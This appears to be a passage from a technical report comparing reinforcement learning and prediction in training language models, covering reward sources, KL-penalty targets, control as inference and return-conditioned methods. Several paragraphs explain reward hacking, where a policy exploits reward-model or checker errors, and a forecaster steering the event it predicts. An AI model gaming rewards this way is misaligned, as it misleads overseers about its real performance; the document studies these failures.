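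Whether a learner predicts or steers depends on whether any part of training gives it credit for its influence on the outcome. Squared error produced both behaviours in the bank run, and REINFORCE can too. In Krueger and colleagues' test, REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 ignored the benefit because it came one step too late to count. With the same discount factor, it would steer depositors, because they react before the forecast is scored. A forecast can still influence the outcome when training gives no credit for that influence. The stable forecast of 0.5 causes two and a half times as many runs as a forecast of 0, though nothing in its training favoured it for causing more runs.

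## Where the reward comes from: checkable answers, human judgements and the model's own votes

A company that trains a language model by reinforcement learning needs a way to judge its replies, and some methods rely more on fact than others. A mathematics problem has the same correct answer for everyone, while a preference between two essays depends on the reader. Some researchers have moved further from fact by letting the model grade its own replies or by assigning grades at random.

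### Answers that a program can check

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the reward is 1 for a final answer of 408 and 0 for anything else. Then 408 is a label in the ordinary sense, fixed before training and independent of the model. But the model usually writes some reasoning before it answers, and nobody has labelled that. Many different lines of working lead to 408, and they all receive the same reward.

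*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats the reasoning as an unobserved variable. The pass rate p, here the probability that the model answers 408, is the sum of the probabilities of every piece of reasoning that leads to that answer. If only three did, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, p would be 0.20. Supervised learning would maximise log p, the log-probability of the label, whereas RL with a pass/fail reward maximises p. Developers can't compute log p directly because there are too many possible pieces of reasoning to add up. According to the paper, they use RL for this reason, not because p is better to maximise.

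A standard series connects the two goals:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Here (1 − p)² is the probability that two independent attempts both fail, (1 − p)³ the probability that three do, and so on. The first term equals p − 1, which has the same gradient as p, so ordinary RL optimises only the first term. At a pass rate of 0.9, the first term is −0.10, which is close to log p at about −0.105. The approximation is poor at a pass rate of 0.01, where the first term is −0.99 and log p is about −4.6.

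Since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, the two goals differ only in how much each question counts when many questions compete to change the same parameters:

| Pass rate | Weight under expected reward | Under GRPO | Under the first 16 terms | Under log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

GRPO divides each question's advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, so a question the model almost always gets right oddly counts as much as one it almost always gets wrong.

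The paper's method, MaxRL, divides the summed update by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts, which changes one line of the usual code. With 2 successes in 16 attempts, each success counts for 1/2 instead of 1/16. With N attempts, the average update is exactly the gradient of the first N terms of the series for log p. More attempts therefore bring MaxRL closer to maximising log p, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce the noise.

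This also restores some of log-loss's incentive to give true probabilities. In the earlier case, where A is right 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, always answering A maximises both expected reward and the sum of the first two terms of the series. But the sum of the first 16 terms is highest when the model gives the answers probabilities of about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07, which are already close to the true ones.

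The cleanest experiment used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where researchers can compute log p exactly. A network received a reward of 1 for sampling the right class. REINFORCE made hardly any progress because an untrained network almost never samples it. MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training once it had enough attempts per picture.

The other experiments had no such benchmark, but MaxRL did better than GRPO in all of them, especially when the model could try repeatedly. On 17-by-17 mazes, a small model trained with MaxRL solved 84% at the first attempt and 94% within 256 attempts. With GRPO the figures were 40% and 43%, so extra attempts hardly helped. On GSM8K, a model with 360 million parameters solved 33% of problems at the first attempt after MaxRL and 29% after GRPO, but within 1,024 attempts it solved 83% and 49%. MaxRL improved more slowly at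 first and overtook GRPO only after about 30 passes through the training problems.

The researchers tested versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 4,096 attempts at each problem. The original model and the GRPO version each solved 23 problems at least once, and the MaxRL version solved 27, a difference of only four problems. MaxRL needs at least one successful attempt at a question to learn from it, and its link to log p holds only for pass/fail rewards. The researchers tried a version for graded rewards, but only on mazes.

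### Rewarding a model for predicting text

Ordinary text also provides checkable answers, because nearly every token is followed by another. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used these answers for RL in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. The model read the start of a passage, reasoned in writing about what might follow, and then guessed. It received a reward of 1 if its guess matched the text and 0 if it didn't.

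The researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. They trained it on solutions to 4,428 competition problems, skipping the tokens that a small model found easy to predict. After training, the model reasoned before each guess and correctly predicted 45% of the easier test tokens and 24% of the hardest. Before training, it got 42% and 20% right by picking its most probable token, but only 3% and 1% when it had to reason first. Much of the training must therefore have gone into learning how to reason before predicting a token.

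The reward works as in the 60/30/10 guessing game, but with tokens, so it favours always guessing the most common continuation. Dong and colleagues also measured success by the share of correct guesses, which can rise while the model's probabilities for the other tokens get worse. So their training uses next tokens as labels but doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

A reward can reproduce next-token training exactly, but only if it depends on the probability the model gave the token. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes next-token prediction as a decision process and identifies the reward implicit in its loss. In this report's terms, the reward for a correct token must equal the 1/p weight described earlier, where p is the token's current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.25 gets a reward of 4.

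Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, chose a reward that keeps the probabilities in play. Their model also writes a thought before each prediction, but it doesn't have to guess a token. The reward is

log(probability of the true token after the thought) − log(its probability without the thought)

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. If the copy assigns the true token a probability of 0.2 and the thought raises this to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If the thought lowers it to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. Averaged over the text, the reward equals the reduction in log-loss due to the thought.

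RLP therefore does reward honest probabilities. In the 60/30/10 case, a thought that leads the model to those probabilities earns about 0.31 more on average than one that leads it to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. However, the update treats the reward as a constant and adjusts only the tokens of the thought. So training selects thoughts that lead to good forecasts, and the forecasts change only because the same network produces the thoughts and the forecasts.

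On a set of mathematics and science tests, RLP raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30.3 to 36.0. Ordinary next-token training on the same text raised it to 30.9. After both versions received the same further training, the RLP version scored 42.5 and the other 39.9. The comparison slightly overstates RLP's advantage, because in mathematics alone the two versions scored almost the same before the further training (31.7 and 30.8). The gap was larger in science, where ordinary training had made the model worse, lowering its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 50 to 42.

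### Paying for honest confidence

A model can also state its confidence in words, and a developer can reward it for being right about that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer together with a probability q that the answer was correct. The reward was

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the model answers A, which has a 60% chance of being right. It earns an average reward of 0.36 if it states its confidence as 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. An answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average when the model states p truthfully, so answering B, which has a 30% chance, and saying so would earn 0.09. The best policy is therefore to give the most probable answer and state its true probability. RL still determines which answer the model gives, but the model now states its forecast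 separately.

The reward for correctness matters because the model, like the newspaper in the bank run, has some control over the event it is forecasting. With the penalty alone, it could answer "banana" to every question with 0% confidence and never lose anything. The reward for a correct answer makes this strategy worse than an honest attempt, but only because the squared penalty is bounded. With log-loss instead, answering A with 60% confidence would earn 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07, while "banana" with 0% would still earn 0. A larger reward for correctness would make "banana" the better choice on fewer questions, but it would still be better on sufficiently hard ones.

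Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. The average gap was 0.37 after pass/fail training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On other kinds of question, the gap was 0.40 for the original model, 0.46 after pass/fail training and 0.21 with the new reward.

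Much of the improvement on HotpotQA didn't need RL, since a separate model, trained by supervised learning to predict whether the answers were correct, had a gap of 0.07. On the other questions its gap was at least 0.24, so using one network to both answer and forecast may have helped a little. Even so, a model whose stated confidence is off by 21 percentage points on unfamiliar questions is not a reliable forecaster.

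### Predicting what people prefer

Most requests to a language model, such as one for a condolence letter, have no answer to check. Developers therefore often ask people to compare two replies to the same prompt, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each reply a score s, and the usual formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the scores into a prediction:

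probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If the reward model scores reply A 1 point higher than reply B, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. A gap of 2 points raises this to 88%. Training minimises log-loss, with the person's choice as the label. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The reward model is therefore fully a predictor, and its scores have no meaning apart from these predictions. Adding 5 to the scores of both replies would leave the predictions unchanged.

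When people disagree, it is less clear what the reward model predicts. If 73 people in 100 prefer answer A to answer B, the best possible gap between the two scores is about 1, and the reward model will still be wrong about the other 27. The correct gap depends on the share of a particular population that prefers A, so it can change if the developer hires different labellers. Majority preference can also conflict with the facts. If most labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, an accurate reward model will give the wrong answer the higher score.

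Sometimes no set of scores can match people's preferences. Suppose a third of people rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To predict these proportions, the reward model would have to score A about 0.69 above B, B about 0.69 above C, and C about 0.69 above A, which is impossible. It predicts best by giving all three the same score, which means predicting 50% for every pair, although nobody in this population is indifferent.

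The policy trained on these scores learns to maximize them, not to predict anyone's choice. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the reward model represents that split as a gap of 1 between the two scores, but the policy gets the highest reward by giving A to everybody, including the 27% who prefer B.

Training also pushes the policy towards replies that the reward model scores too high by mistake. Suppose 1,000 replies are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score will then be about 1.6 too high on average. The reward model would predict that 83% of people prefer this reply to a typical one, when only half would. Researchers call exploiting such errors reward hacking, and Dong and colleagues give it as a reason to prefer rewards that a rule can check. Developers usually limit it by penalising the policy for moving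 far from the model they started with.

Programs that check answers have exploitable faults too, but a model has to find a fault by chance before it can learn to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning such exploits even when researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

### The majority as answer key

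If there are no labels and no labellers, the model can vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each test question 64 times, took the commonest answer as the label, and rewarded the attempts that agreed with it. They trained on the test questions themselves but never used the correct answers. These are some of the results, in percentages of correct answers:

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500 (competition problems), before and after |
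|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

On MATH-500, the Qwen model did almost as well training on its own votes as it did training on the correct answers. In another test, a smaller Qwen model finished more than 20 percentage points above the accuracy it got by voting before training. This was possible because the vote is repeated during training, so the labels improve as the model does.

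When the label is the majority vote of the model's own answers, the target depends entirely on the model. TD learning also uses the learner's own estimates, but each of its targets includes a reward from outside. Majority voting amplifies the model's existing preference. If the model chooses between two answers and gives the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote over 64 samples picks it about 95% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote picks the wrong answer about 95% of the time. Training then moves the model towards unanimity, and once it is unanimous it earns the full reward whether or not the answer is correct.

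Zuo and colleagues suggest that even wrong labels might do little harm, because of an effect they call a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on the AIME problems, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

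The 92% figure doesn't show that training favours correct answers. Imagine 100 attempts at a problem whose answer is 12. Seventeen attempts give 7, five give 12, and the other 78 are scattered over different wrong answers. The most common answer, 7, becomes the label, and 78% of the rewards are correct because the scattered answers rightly get none. But only the 17 attempts that give 7 are rewarded, so the update makes 7 more likely and treats 12 like any other wrong answer. Any real progress has to come from questions where the most common answer is right, or from habits that help on all questions.

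Some of the results point to such habits. Before training, the smaller Qwen model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest. It should have done much better on the easy ones if weak mathematics had been its main problem. Its replies to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and it solved 71% of the easiest problems but only 39% of the hardest. Before training, it had probably often failed to finish with a readable answer. Voting can correct this because an unfinished reply has no answer that could match the others.

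Later papers mostly try to stop the method from reinforcing wrong answers that the model gives often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and then gains votes in each round, and uses an external tool to check answers before they become labels. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise mainly rules answers out. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards every answer except the most common one, although the right answer may be a common runner-up. Of these remedies, only the tool adds information that the model didn't already have.

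### Rewards from a coin toss

A reward can also be unrelated to the reply. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* reports both figures and adds that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and that the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

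The REINFORCE formula doesn't explain the gain, because rewards that don't depend on the reply have no effect on the average update. The gain must come from something else in the training or from the model.

Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was clipping, which in GRPO limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. If the upper limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, which is only 1.11 times its old probability. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so random updates end up strengthening what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which seems to suit these problems.

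Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination. But it also reports training on data it describes as clean, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's replies are. *Checking the Checkers* summarises a third position, that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. It describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

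*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines how the prompt affects training with random rewards. The researchers gave an OLMo-2 model strings of random tokens and rewarded its replies at random. In one version "Solve the math problem" came before the string, and in the other the model saw only the string. After 500 steps the two versions had sharply different accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The researchers propose that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce. They also found that two checkpoints of the same model changed by different amounts when trained on identical replies with identical rewards.

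These results make it harder to judge the experiments with voting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 36.7 points on MATH-500 from majority rewards, but it also gained more than 20 from random rewards, so its improvement is weak evidence that it learned from the votes. Llama-3.1-8B's 15-point gain from voting is better evidence, because Llama models gained little from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

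## Turning rewards into a target that can be predicted

Ordinary RL trains the policy to maximise a reward, whether that reward comes from an answer key, a reward model or a vote, without giving the policy's probabilities a target distribution to match. Some methods use the rewards to build such a target, or to turn the policy's own attempts into labels, so that training looks much more like fitting a forecast to data.

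### A penalty that creates a target

The penalty that developers use to limit reward hacking holds the policy close to the model as it was before RL, called the reference model. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same replies, it is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

which is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes the result. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, training maximises

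J = expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β is the strength of the penalty.

Take the earlier prompt where replies A, B and C earn 1, 0.8 and 0, and the model starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If β is 0.5, a policy that always answers A earns a reward of 1 but pays a penalty of 0.5 × ln 5, or about 0.80, so J is only about 0.20. The untrained model pays no penalty and scores 0.60. The best policy does better than either, and it has a simple formula:

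q(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies A's reference probability by e² (about 7.39), B's by e^1.6 (about 4.95) and C's by 1. The products are 1.48, 2.48 and 0.30. Their sum, 4.25, is Z, and dividing each product by it gives the target probabilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
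| Target with β = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Target with β = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the target approaches a policy that always answers A, which is the policy ordinary RL eventually produces. The target in *TMPO* is a special case in which the reference probabilities are equal and β is 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the short proof that q is the best policy. Taking the logarithm of the formula for q and rearranging gives

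r(a) = β log q(a) − β log π₀(a) + β log Z

Putting this into J makes the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

J = β log Z − β × KL(π, q)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising J is the same as minimising the policy's divergence from q. In the example, β log Z is 0.724 and the untrained model's divergence from q is 0.248. J is therefore 0.724 − 0.5 × 0.248 = 0.60, which agrees with the direct calculation.

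The penalty also gives training a stopping point. If we treat it as part of the reward, the adjusted reward for reply a is r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)). At the start, the adjusted rewards are the original 1, 0.8 and 0. At the target, all three equal 0.724, so every reply has an advantage of zero and the updates become zero, as they do under log-loss once the model matches the data.

### What the target forecasts

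The formula for q has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), a tutorial on "control as inference", makes the connection by adding an imaginary variable that records whether each step was "optimal". The probability that a step was optimal is the exponential of its reward. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the rewards must not be positive. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this without changing the result.

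In the example with β at 0.5, replies A, B and C would be stamped "optimal" with probabilities of 1, 0.67 and 0.14. If the reference model wrote thousands of replies and the unstamped ones were thrown away, 35% of the rest would be A, 58% B and 7% C, the same proportions as in the target. So q is a prediction of what the reference model wrote, given that the reply was stamped.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) apply this reading to language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and training approximates the updated distribution. They object to plain reward maximisation because it would collapse the model onto its highest-scoring text, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, whereas a language model should be able to produce more than one text.

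Korbak and colleagues point out that RL without the penalty degrades a model's fluency and variety, while Generative Distributional Control gets results comparable to RL with the penalty. This method isn't equivalent to RL, and it minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(q, π). The researchers conclude that penalised RL succeeds because it approaches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

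This explains convincingly why the penalty prevents collapse, but it is a less convincing reason to discard reward maximisation, because the reward determines the target in both methods, and with β at 0.1 the target already gives A 75% of the probability. The Bayesian view is useful in practice because it separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. For instance, a developer who wants to rule out reply C can set its target probability to zero and rescale the others to 0.29 and 0.71. The developer can then produce this distribution without any training by discarding every C that the reference model generates.

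But nobody stamps the model's replies, so the event being forecast never happens. If the developer lowers β from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability of A rises from 0.35 to 0.75. No observation could show which probability is correct, because β reflects the developer's judgment of how much reward justifies a given departure from the reference model.

The target is fixed once the developer has chosen the reward, the reference model and β, but training still uses samples from the policy, as in ordinary RL, rather than from the target. This changes how heavily different mistakes are penalised. A policy that never gives C but gives A and B in the right ratio has a divergence KL(π, q) of 0.07. The same policy's divergence is infinite when measured over samples from the target, as in supervised learning, because 7% of those samples would be C, which the policy gives zero probability. Both divergences are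 zero when the policy matches the target exactly, so they favour different policies only if the model can't match it.

Training may also stop well before it converges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the Bayesian result describes where training converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance from where it started. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited help with choosing training settings such as β.

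### Luck and ignorance

When actions have random results, conditioning on the imaginary stamp can make the worse action more probable. Suppose an agent can take a bet that pays 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, or a safe option that always pays 0.9. It initially chooses each half the time, and β is 0.05. The evidence for the safe option is e^18. The evidence for the bet is the average over winning and losing, 0.2 × e^20 + 0.8, which is about one and a half times larger. Given the stamp, the probability that the agent took the bet is therefore about 60%. This probability approaches 100% as β approaches 0, even though the bet pays only 0.2 on average.

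The calculation is correct. A stamp is evidence of good luck as well as of a good action, and nearly all the stamped bets were winners. Levine explains that an agent that copies this distribution acts as if it could influence the odds. His remedy is to hold the odds fixed and let only the policy change. In effect, this averages the bet's reward before exponentiating it, which gives e⁴ for the bet and e¹⁸ for the safe option, so the bet's probability falls below one in a million.

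Levine calls the remedy "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from simply conditioning on success, though he shows that it is a recognised kind of approximate inference. The remedy requires someone to specify which parts of the world the agent controls, and plain conditioning has no way to include that information. Text generation partly avoids the problem, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text.

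Another difficulty arises when the agent doesn't know what reward an action gives. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) illustrates this with a problem that has one unknown action. Suppose there are ten actions. One gives a reward of 1, eight give very slightly less, and the last gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. The agent should try the last action once. It can keep choosing that action if the reward is +2, and if the reward is −2, it has lost only 3 compared with the best action and never needs to try the last one again.

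The usual form of control as inference averages the unknown action's two possible rewards, gets 0, and treats the action as if its reward were known to be 0. The agent then picks it about 1.5% of the time with β at 0.5, and about once in 200,000 tries with β at 0.1. O'Donoghue and colleagues measured how much reward different methods lost on average compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start. The best possible method lost 1.5, and Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, lost 2. The losses of soft Q-learning, a standard method based on control as inference, grew in proportion to the number of actions, even at its best setting.

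They also propose a fix called K-learning, which exponentiates before averaging over what the agent doesn't know. With β at 0.5, the unknown action gets a weight of (e⁴ + e⁻⁴)/2, or about 27, while each of the others gets 7.4, so the agent picks the unknown action 29% of the time. K-learning lost at most 2.2 in the test.

This reverses the order of Levine's remedy. Exponentiating first makes an agent optimistic. Optimism about an unknown action does little harm, since one try shows whether it was justified, but losing a bet doesn't improve the odds of the next one. So an agent has to treat luck and ignorance differently, even though both can appear as probabilities in the same model.

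O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that methods based on control as inference can do extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty, provided nobody takes their "probabilities of optimality" literally. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) is more radical and defines optimal behaviour as the updated distribution itself, without reference to rewards. This definition would justify sampling actions from the distribution instead of always choosing the most probable one, but it wouldn't by itself lead an agent to try what it knows least about.

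The objection also leaves the KL formula intact. The target q uses the true average reward of every reply, including those the policy has never tried, so it is correct even though the learner still has to discover those rewards. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that RL has always been an inference problem, but one that includes inferring how each possible action would change what the agent knows. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead, so only the simplest problems can be solved exactly in practice.

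### Asking for a result

Another approach uses reward as an input and trains the system to predict the recorded action from the situation and the return that followed. Schmidhuber (2019) proposed this in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, on the grounds that even a failed attempt shows how to get some return. If an agent aims for ten points and gets three, its actions are a correct example of how to get three. After training, a user asks for a high return, and the system produces the actions it predicts for that return.

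*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which the starting state offers two actions. The first earns 2 points but leads to a state where the only action loses 1 point and ends the episode. The second earns 1 point and ends the episode immediately. A system trained on these episodes takes the second action when asked for 1 point in one step, and the first when asked for 1 point in two steps. Any stretch of experience can serve as a training example, so Schmidhuber calculates that a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples.

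Srivastava and colleagues present their method as a way around Barto and Dietterich's one-way conversion. It starts with random episodes, trains on the best ones so far, sets target returns between their average and somewhat above it, and adds the resulting episodes to the collection. On some tasks it matched or beat established RL methods. But the log-loss doesn't favour high returns, so the improvement comes from choosing which episodes to keep and which returns to target. The researchers say their method doesn't formally maximise expected return.

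*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to offline RL, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself. It used the type of network found in language models to predict the next action from a sequence of past states and actions, along with the returns still to be collected. The method matched or exceeded leading offline methods on Atari games, simulated control tasks and a puzzle that requires remembering a key.

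This is prediction in the full sense, because the labels are recorded actions that the learner is given and cannot change. But an accurate prediction can still be a bad choice. Suppose the bet was taken in half the recorded episodes and the safe option in the other half. Every episode with a return of 1 was a winning bet, so when a user asks for a return of 1, an accurate predictor always predicts "bet". It then earns 0.2 on average, when the safe option would have earned 0.9.

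Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyse such failures. With unlimited data, the trained system's probability for an action is

P(action | state, return) = P(action | state) × P(return | state, action) / P(return | state)

where all the probabilities on the right describe the recordings. This is plain conditioning again, without a remedy for luck.

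Asking for 0.9 would solve the problem with the bet, but only someone who knew that 0.9 was the best average available would know to ask for it. In another of their cases, no request works. Suppose one action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, but makes up only 10% of the recorded choices. The other action, which makes up the remaining 90%, gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Returns of 1 then come equally often from each action (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so a system asked for 1 chooses between them at random and averages 0.5. If asked for 0, it chooses the better action only about 1% of the time.

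Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove when the method succeeds. With enough data and a suitable request, it falls short of the best possible return by at most

ε × (1/α + 3) × H²

where ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is the share of recorded episodes with the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If nothing is random, ε is zero and the method finds the best policy, as long as some recordings achieved the best return.

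Even then, it may need an enormous number of recordings. In one deterministic example, the better of two routes offers twice as much reward per step, but the recordings contain its rewarding action only a tenth of the time. Modest returns therefore come mostly from the worse route, and only a return too high for the worse route to produce identifies the better one. If an episode has H steps, at most one recording in 10^(H/2) has such a return, which is one in ten billion for 20 steps. Q-learning would need only some examples of each individual step.

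Q-learning can combine parts of different episodes, which is called stitching. Suppose one episode goes from P to Q and ends badly, while another goes from R to Q and ends well. Q-learning can learn that an agent at P should go to Q and then follow the second episode. A predictor conditioned on whole-episode returns has no training example that starts at P and ends well, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that such predictors can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data.

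Schmidhuber also describes training a system to obtain more than a given return, which reduces the problem with luck. In the example with the bet, a system asked for more than 0.85 would choose the safe option five times in six, because safe episodes always meet the request and bets meet it only when they win. However, if asked for more than 0.95, it would always bet.

A more thorough fix is to label each recorded action with the average return it leads to. A winning bet would then be labelled 0.2, and a request for 0.9 would select the safe option. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls stitching the central limitation of Decision Transformers and lists two variants that address it. QDT replaces the recorded returns with estimates from Q-learning, while Elastic DT varies how much of the past the network uses, so that it can ignore a poor start. These changes improve the method, but labelling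 actions with average returns brings back the value estimates that the method was supposed to avoid.

### Labels from the learner itself

A learner can also produce better labels than its own first guesses, as AlphaZero did by searching. Its neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before playing a move, the program uses both to explore hundreds of possible continuations, returning more often to moves that turn out well. Training then adjusts the probabilities to match how often the search tried each move, and the estimate of the winner to match the result of the game.

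If the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search tries them 200, 560 and 40 times, the target is each move's share of the tries: 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. Like a label, this target corrects the probabilities of all the moves at once. Dalvi uses AlphaZero to illustrate the difference between taking actions and predicting, but he deliberately leaves out the search that produces these labels.

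The labels depend on the network, since its probabilities and estimates guide the search. As the network improves, the same position can get a different label. The search can improve on the network because the program can use the rules to work out the consequences of a move without playing it. The results of finished games also correct the network's estimates of the winner, so the labels aren't based entirely on its own outputs.

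For language models, a simpler method is to sample many replies, keep the good ones and train on them as if they were labels. This is fine-tuning on filtered samples. With graded rewards, the filter can keep each reply with a probability equal to its reward. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, it keeps every A, 80% of the Bs and no Cs. The remaining data contain A and B in the ratio 0.2 to 0.4, so the first target is 0.33, 0.67 and 0. If the model matches it and then produces the samples for another round, the target changes:

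| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |

Each round is ordinary supervised learning, which is complete once the model matches the target distribution. Repeating the rounds maximises reward, because each round multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 1.25.

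The target from the KL penalty behaves in the same way if the developer replaces the reference model with the newly trained one after each round. Five rounds with β at 0.5 multiply each reply's original probability by exp(r/0.5) five times, which equals multiplying it once by exp(r/0.1). The final target is therefore 0.75, 0.25 and 0.00, the same as after one round with a weaker penalty, β at 0.1. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training web-browsing agents, likewise observes that only the number of rounds limits how far the model moves in filtered fine-tuning.

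Filtering in proportion to reward also works when rewards depend on luck. If choices start evenly split between the bet and the safe option, the filter keeps 20% of the bets and 90% of the safe choices, so the bet's share falls to 18% after one round and about 5% after two. A filter that keeps only perfect scores would instead leave only winning bets.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show how one round of fine-tuning on curated samples relates to RL. They first rewrite expected reward as an average over the old model's samples, with each sample's reward multiplied by x, the new model's probability for the sample divided by the old model's. Because x is always at least 1 + log x, replacing x with 1 + log x gives a lower bound on the expected reward. With pass/fail rewards, raising this bound is the same as minimising log-loss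 on the samples that passed.

The bound is exact at the start, when x is 1, but becomes looser as the model changes. Suppose a question has one correct answer, to which the old model gave a probability of 0.01. If the new model gives it p, the expected reward is p but the bound is only

0.01 × (1 + log(p/0.01))

At p = 0.5 the bound is about 0.05, a tenth of the true expected reward. Raising p further also adds 50 times less to the bound than to the expected reward, so training does little to improve the model on this question if other questions compete for the same parameters. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the related observation that without negative examples, the model tends to stay close to whatever produced the data, which limits its progress until someone collects new samples.

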